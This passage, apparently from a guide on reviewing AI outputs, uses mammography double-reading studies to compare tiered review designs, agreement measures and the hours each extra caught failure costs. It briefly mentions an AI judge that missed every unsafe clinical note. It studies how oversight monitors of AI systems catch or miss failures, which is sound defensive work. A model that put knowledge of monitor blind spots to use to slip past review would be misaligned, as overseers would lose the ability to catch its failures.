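The reviewers are equally good in both columns, but kappa makes them look almost useless when failures are rare. Quinn and colleagues found a similar distortion in the English data. Readers agreed more often at later screens than at first ones (97.2% against 93.6%), yet kappa was 0.62 for both. Kappa was also higher for women with cancer than for women without it, even though readers agreed less often about those with cancer. The researchers concluded that kappa is unsuitable for screening and preferred percentage agreement, Gwet's agreement coefficient,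 and a version of kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias.

Those measures make it easier to compare groups with different prevalence, but they do not reveal misses. For a yes-or-no verdict, the adjusted kappa is twice the proportion of agreement, minus one, so two reviewers who cleared every case would get a perfect score. Among the 1,279 women with cancer at English first screens, the two readers agreed on 1,148 (89.8%), but in 461 of those cases (40%) both had cleared the woman.

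Agreement with experts can hide the same problem, as it did with the AI judge that missed every unsafe clinical note. Reports of agreement should therefore include the full two-by-two table of verdicts, which shows how many cases each reviewer flagged alone.

### What to report for each tier

A short list of measures, reported separately for the filter, the first reviewers, the second reviewers and the arbitrators, would cover most of what a manager needs:

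| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Flags | Share of cases flagged, and share of flags that investigation confirmed |
| Planted-case sensitivity | Planted failures caught out of those planted, for each kind of failure |
| Audit of cleared cases | Cases sampled, failures found, and upper limit on the rate |
| Dismissed flags later confirmed | Number, and share of all dismissed flags that anyone rechecked |
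| Delay | Median and longest time from output to flag and from flag to decision; for missed failures, time from output to discovery |

Teams should report counts as well as percentages, because many of the counts will be small. A tier that catches 18 of 20 planted failures has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 68% to 99%. Teams should also report the longest delay as well as the median, since one urgent flag that waits a week can matter more than a hundred quick decisions.

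The flag rate is the easiest of these measures to collect. It can help identify weak reviewers, but it can't confirm that a reviewer is good. Renshaw and colleagues compared how often individual laboratory staff called smears abnormal with how many abnormal smears they caught. When the laboratory as a whole caught 85%, staff who flagged less also tended to miss more (a correlation of 0.83). In a group selected to catch 95% overall, the two measures were not correlated. Each comparison covered only 11 people.

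Monthly figures for rare failures vary by chance. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using cumulative-sum charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on audited cases. These charts add up small departures from the expected rate until the total crosses a threshold. They also recommend re-scoring a fixed set of cases alongside fresh ones. A change in the judge's scores on the fixed set means the judge has changed. If those scores stay the same while clinicians find more failures in fresh cases, the cause may be the model under review or a new mix of tasks, and the judge may no longer be reliable on the cases it now receives.

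## Comparing the cost and yield of tiered designs

Once a team knows what each tier catches and how many hours it uses, it can work out what an extra catch costs. For a design A and a more expensive design B,

cost per extra failure caught = (cost of B − cost of A) ÷ (failures B catches − failures A catches).

Health economists call this the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. B's average cost per failure caught is a poor substitute because it also counts the failures that A would have caught for less.

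### One reader or two in Barcelona

A screening programme in Barcelona had two radiologists separately read the digital mammograms of 28,636 women. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* compares the actual results with those the first radiologist would have produced alone, and with a compromise in which only first-time attenders get two readers.

| Design | Cancers found | Total cost | Average cost per cancer |
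|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 137 | €1,135,445 | €8,287 |
| Two readers for first-time attenders, one for the rest | 138 | €1,188,756 | €8,614 |
| Two readers for everyone | 148 | €1,318,968 | €8,912 |

Double reading for everyone found 11 more cancers than single reading and cost €183,523 more, or €16,684 per extra cancer. The average cost per cancer found rose by only €625, which greatly understates the cost of finding each extra one. Staff time, mainly for reading and settling disagreements, accounted for 72% of the extra spending, and further tests accounted for nearly all the rest.

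All three designs shared €855,298 of costs, such as taking the X-rays. Excluding those, the first reader's work and the tests that followed cost about €2,000 per cancer found, so each additional cancer found by the second reader cost about eight times as much.

The researchers concluded that double reading did not appear cost-effective. One of their reasons was that the detection rates, 5.17 and 4.78 per 1,000 women, did not differ significantly. That test is weak, because it treats the two totals as if they came from different women. The same 11 cancers also raised sensitivity from 87.8% to 94.8%, and that difference was statistically significant. (Those percentages assume 156 cancers in all. If all 16 interval cancers that followed double reading count as misses, sensitivity rose from 83.5% to 90.2%.)

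The researchers accepted that their study might be too small to detect the expected difference. Allowing for chance, the 11 extra cancers are compatible with a long-run average of about 5 to 20, so each one could cost from about €9,000 to €33,000. *Double versus single reading of mammograms in a breast cancer screening programme* (2016) covers 57,157 mammograms and gives a similar cost per extra cancer. Double reading with consensus and arbitration cost €334,341 more than using one reader and found 4.6 cancers per 1,000 instead of 4.2. That is roughly 23 more cancers at about €15,000 each, although the difference in detection could also be due to chance.

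The other reason was that finding each extra cancer cost twice as much as finding the average cancer with one reader. But a second reader looks for what the first one missed, so the extra cancers will nearly always cost more than average to find. Whether €16,684 is too much depends on what finding the cancer is worth to the woman, and the researchers did not estimate the years of life that earlier detection would save.

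### Why first-time attenders were a poor choice

In Barcelona, giving only first-time attenders a second reader would have added one cancer, whereas giving every woman one added eleven. Finding that one cancer cost €53,312, while finding the ten among other women cost about €13,000 each. First-time attenders seem a sensible group to choose because their readers have no earlier images for comparison and cancer is more common among them. Readers found 7.4 cancers per 1,000 first-time attenders and 4.6 per 1,000 other women.

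With so few cancers, that split could be chance, but the English data show a difference in the same direction. Per 10,000 women screened, Quinn and colleagues found 9.3 with cancer whom only the second reader flagged at first screens, and 10.7 at later screens. There were about 30 false flags for each of those cancers at first screens and 11 at later ones.

If the first reviewer already catches most of the failures in a risky group of cases, a second reviewer may therefore find more missed failures in a group that looks safer but is harder to judge. A team should rank groups by how many missed failures a second reviewer finds in each.

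### Studies that found second opinions worthwhile

Finnish researchers got a similar result but were less critical of the cost. In three screening centres in the early 1990s, two readers found 290 cancers in 95,423 mammograms, and one reader would have found 261. Each extra cancer cost US$25,523 to find, 39% more than the average cancer found by one reader. The researchers did not consider this drastically higher, but they warned that the cost per year of life saved might be.

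Each extra cancer that the second reader found cost at least as much in Finland as in Barcelona. The Finnish second reader looked like better value mainly because the programme already spent more on each cancer that one reader found. Comparing the cost of each extra cancer found with the average cost therefore makes a second reviewer look better when the rest of the process is expensive, and that expense is a bad reason to add one.

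The number of cancers a second reader adds also varies between programmes. Dinnes, Moss and colleagues reviewed the older evidence in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening* and found gains of 3 to 11 cancers per 10,000 women. Barcelona's gain was 3.8. In the English records used in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, the second reader flagged 7.8 detected cancers per 10,000 women that the first reader had not. If Barcelona had matched the English rate for the same money, each extra cancer detected would have cost about €8,200.

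Experience may explain some of the variation. The European Commission's panel noted that double reading brings more benefit when readers are less experienced. When both readers see at least 5,000 mammograms a year, as they did in Barcelona, double reading tends to add false flags. However, readers in England meet the same minimum, and double reading with arbitration reduced recalls there. The panel's pooled estimates imply about 12 extra false flags for each extra cancer found. Of the panel's 20 voting members, ten called the benefit small, nine called it moderate and one abstained.

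In pathology, second opinions can save money. Researchers projected the diagnoses of the 115 pathologists described earlier onto all the breast biopsies that Americans have in a year. They estimated that care over the following 12 months would cost $6.049 billion without second opinions, and $5.907 billion with second opinions on every initial diagnosis of invasive cancer, carcinoma in situ or atypia. The share of women who received too much treatment would fall from 4.7% to 1.8%, and the savings would more than cover the cost of the second opinions. Second opinions on every biopsy would give the most accurate diagnoses but would not save money.

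A similar projection for skin biopsies estimated that getting a second opinion on every case would add more than $10 million in costs per 100,000 biopsies. Getting one only when the pathologist wanted it or the laboratory required it would save more than $1.9 million.

These savings come from overturning false alarms, which cost money immediately. Both projections stop after one year, so they leave out most of the later costs of a missed cancer. The projections support getting a second opinion before an expensive response to a flag, such as surgery or suspending a customer's service, but they are weak evidence about the value of finding missed failures.

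### When replacing a reader costs more

Saving on reading can raise the total cost. In the CADET II trial, one reader with computer-aided detection had found almost as many cancers as two readers. Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues (2011), in *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?*, worked out what the software would cost a screening unit of average size, per 1,000 women:

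| Item | Change in cost |
|---|---|
| Second readings no longer needed | −£1,176 |
| Equipment and upgrades | +£496 |
| Maintenance | +£148 |
| Training | +£20 |
| Assessment of the extra women recalled | +£764 |
| Total | about +£250 |

A reading took just under a minute and cost £1.17, while assessing a recalled woman cost £153, about 130 times as much. The single reader with software recalled five more women per 1,000, which used up most of the savings. After paying for the software, the unit had £512 left per 1,000 women, enough to assess only about three more.

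The result depends heavily on the cost of reading. If each reading took a minute and a half, the software would save money in units of every size. It would also save money if radiologists did all the reading, but not if lower-paid staff did it. Guerriero and colleagues left out the cost of arbitration. Including it would have made the software look more expensive if a person had to settle every disagreement with it.

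Current AI readers are more accurate than earlier ones, and economic models of them are more favourable. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* simulates 100,000 British women invited to screening from the age of 50. Replacing both human readers with AI was most likely to be cost-effective, and replacing one was also better value than current practice. Keeping both human readers and adding AI produced the largest health gain but cost too much.

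The gain from replacing both readers is almost entirely financial. For the 163,016 women invited for the first time in 2024, the researchers estimated savings of £26.01 million and a total benefit of £26.29 million, valuing each year of life in full health at £20,000. The remaining £0.28 million is the health gain, equal to about 14 years in full health across all the women. The researchers also warned that the improvement in accuracy might shrink in routine use, as it did when the London arbitrators dismissed correct AI flags.

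*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* favours a different design, in which AI supports radiologists, because its model gives that design the best balance of cost and benefit. AI alone may find more cancers, but it costs more, partly because of the follow-up it creates. The two models give different results on whether removing the last human reader is good value, so a developer can't assume either result holds for the review of AI outputs, but it can use the same method with its own prices.

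### Five designs for one queue

The earlier example has a queue of 100,000 AI outputs, 20 of which are severe failures. The first reviewer catches 14 of them (70%) and wrongly flags 4,999 harmless outputs (5%).

The second reviewer's behaviour has to depend on the first one's decision, because reviewers tend to miss the same cases. The illustrative values below follow the counts for English mammogram readers in Quinn and colleagues' study. Nobody has measured the equivalent values for AI outputs.

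| Cases | Share the second reviewer flags | English counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the first reviewer caught | 93% | 687 of 738 (93%) |
| Failures the first reviewer missed | 15% | 80 of 541 (15%) |
| Harmless cases the first reviewer flagged | 60% | 4,492 of 7,517 (60%) |
| Harmless cases the first reviewer cleared | 2% | 3.1% at first screens, 1.2% at later ones |

The first three English figures come from first screens. Overall, this second reviewer is about as accurate as the first. It catches 70% of failures and wrongly flags 4.9% of harmless outputs.

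Two of the designs need further assumptions. In the arbitration design, two people read every output and a third settles disagreements, upholding 70% of the correct flags and 25% of the false ones. The 25% is realistic, because English centres recalled about a quarter of the women on whom readers disagreed, nearly all of whom had no cancer. The 70% is a guess. In the risk-based design, a second reviewer reads the 10,000 highest-risk outputs, which contain 12 of the 20 failures, and a flag from either reviewer is enough to escalate. The team also audits a random 1,000 of the other cleared outputs.

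The table gives average results. The second column of catches is for a second reviewer who finds 60% of the first one's misses, with everything else unchanged.

| Design | Failures caught | Failures caught if the second reviewer finds 60% of misses | False flags | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 14.0 | 14.0 | 4,999 | 100,000 |
| Second review of flagged cases only | 13.0 | 13.0 | 2,999 | 105,013 |
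| Either rule on everything | 14.9 | 17.6 | 6,899 | 200,000 |
| Arbitration of disagreements | 14.3 | 16.2 | 3,974 | 203,901 |
| High-risk tenth plus random audit | 14.5 | 16.2 | 5,209 | 111,000 |

Second review of flagged cases takes about 5,000 readings and removes 2,000 false flags, but it also removes the flag from one real failure. The both rule gives the same result with about twice the total reading. The either rule doubles the reading and catches, on average, less than one more failure. In about two queues out of five, its second reviewer would find no failure that the first had missed.

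Better training or more time per case could achieve as much. If either raised the first reviewer's sensitivity from 70% to 74.5%, that reviewer alone would catch the same 14.9 failures. Teams should test that option before they double their staff.

Arbitration catches more failures than a single reviewer only if the arbitrator upholds at least 52% of the disputed flags that are correct. Below that, the team does more than twice as many reviews and catches fewer failures. The risk-based design catches slightly more failures than arbitration with about half as many reviews, but it leaves more false flags. Almost all its additional catches come from the high-risk tenth of outputs. The random audit would find a missed failure less than once in 50 queues, so it is useful for estimating how many failures remain.

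In the English data, second readers flagged 15% of the cancers that first readers missed, but those misses include cancers that nobody could have seen. If 92 of the cancers that both readers missed were visible, as estimated earlier, the second readers flagged 80 of the 172 visible cancers that the first readers missed, or 47%. Someone who knows what to look for can often see a failure in an AI transcript, so the share for AI review could be closer to 47%, or higher if the reviewers have different training.

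The second reviewer in the 60% column is also more accurate overall, with a sensitivity of 83%. A second reviewer who finds 60% of the first reviewer's misses but has an overall sensitivity of 70% would confirm only 74% of the first reviewer's correct flags. With that pair, the either rule would still catch 17.6 failures, but arbitration would catch 15.4 and second review of flagged cases only 10.4. Any rule that lets one reviewer cancel the other's flag is therefore poorly suited to a pair chosen for different skills.

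### What each extra catch costs in hours

To compare the designs, a team has to express readings and false flags in the same unit. Suppose a reading takes three minutes, an arbitration takes 15 minutes, and investigating a false flag takes an hour. The table compares three designs with one reviewer. It leaves out the 70 hours for the random audit and its false flags, because the audit is meant to measure misses.

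| Design | Extra hours | Hours per extra failure, second reviewer finds 15% of misses | Hours per extra failure, second reviewer finds 60% of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reading of the high-risk tenth | 690 | 1,280 | 320 |
| Either rule on everything | 6,900 | 7,670 | 1,920 |
| Arbitration of disagreements | 4,950 | 14,700 | 2,220 |

The figure for the either rule is an average, and the hours needed to catch each additional failure rise steeply beyond the high-risk tenth. A team that already gives that tenth a second reading would need another 6,210 hours to do the same for the other nine tenths. If the second reviewer finds 15% of the failures the first one missed, the extra reading would catch only 0.36 more failures, which works out to 17,250 hours per failure.

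For any group of cases, a second reading under the either rule is worth its cost when

cost of a missed failure > (r + w × f) ÷ (q × c),

where

- r is the cost of one reading;
- w is the share of cases on which the second reviewer adds a false flag;
- f is the cost of investigating a false flag;
- q is the share of cases that are failures the first reviewer missed;
- c is the share of those failures that the second reviewer finds.

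In the high-risk tenth, r is 0.05 hours, w is 0.019, f is 1 hour, q is 3.6 in 10,000 and c is 0.15, which gives the 1,280 hours in the table. The damage from a missed failure should include harm to people outside the company, converted into the same unit. At $100 an hour, a second reading of the high-risk tenth is worthwhile if a missed failure does more than about $128,000 of damage.

### What changes the ranking

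Sorting outputs accurately by risk matters about as much as having a second reviewer who can find failures the first reviewer missed. The next table gives the hours of second reading needed to find each extra failure in the highest-risk tenth of outputs.

| Failures that fall in the high-risk tenth | Second reviewer finds 15% of misses | Second reviewer finds 60% of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no better than chance) | 7,670 | 1,920 |
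| 60% | 1,280 | 320 |
| 90% | 850 | 210 |

If sorting outputs by risk works no better than chance, catching each extra failure takes as many second reviews as it does when the second reviewer reads everything. Arbitration would catch more failures than the risk-based design if the high-risk tenth of outputs held fewer than about 37% of all failures, or 62% with the better second reviewer. These calculations assume that the first reviewer misses the same share of failures in every group. In Barcelona, the second reading caught the fewest extra cancers in the group with the most cancer, so a team should check that assumption before relying on its risk ratings.

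How much review is worth buying depends on the cost of a missed failure. The next table uses the times assumed above to show which design has the lowest total cost, including missed failures.

| Cheapest design | Cost of a missed failure, second reviewer finds 15% of misses | Cost of a missed failure, second reviewer finds 60% of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second review of flagged cases only | Below 1,600 hours | Below 780 hours |
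| Second reading of the high-risk tenth | 1,600 to 17,250 hours | 780 to 4,300 hours |
| Either rule on everything | Above 17,250 hours | Above 4,300 hours |

A team reviewing for rude answers would be at the top of this table, where letting a second reviewer dismiss flags saves more than it loses, while a team looking for instructions that could kill people would probably be at the bottom. Neither one reviewer alone nor arbitration ever has the lowest total loss in this example, but arbitration becomes more attractive as false flags do more damage. With the better second reviewer, arbitration catches about as many failures as the risk-based design and raises about 1,200 fewer false flags. Its total loss is therefore lower than that of the risk-based design once a false flag does more than about four and a half hours' worth of damage, as one might if it suspended a paying customer or stopped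 an agent halfway through a long job.

The length of a reading can also change the answer. In Guerriero and colleagues' model, assessments cost so much more than readings that a small rise in recalls offset about two thirds of the saving on reading. With agent transcripts, reading may be the main expense. If a reading takes an hour, as an investigation does, and the second reviewer finds 15% of the failures the first missed, applying the either rule to every case takes about 113,000 hours per extra failure caught. Reading accounts for 98% of that time, so the team would save more by choosing fewer cases for a second reading than by avoiding false flags.

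Most of these inputs are easy to measure, because reading times and false flags accumulate quickly. The share of misses that the second reviewer finds is harder to measure, because a queue with 20 failures produces only about six misses, and the team may never discover most of them. The team can get more misses to measure by planting failures. If it plants 200 and the first reviewer misses 60, a second reviewer who finds 9 of those has a measured share of 15%, but the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 27%. Across that range, the either rule would take about 4,300 to 16,400 hours per extra failure caught. Even a large test may therefore settle the question only if a second reading of everything is clearly within the team's available hours or clearly beyond them.
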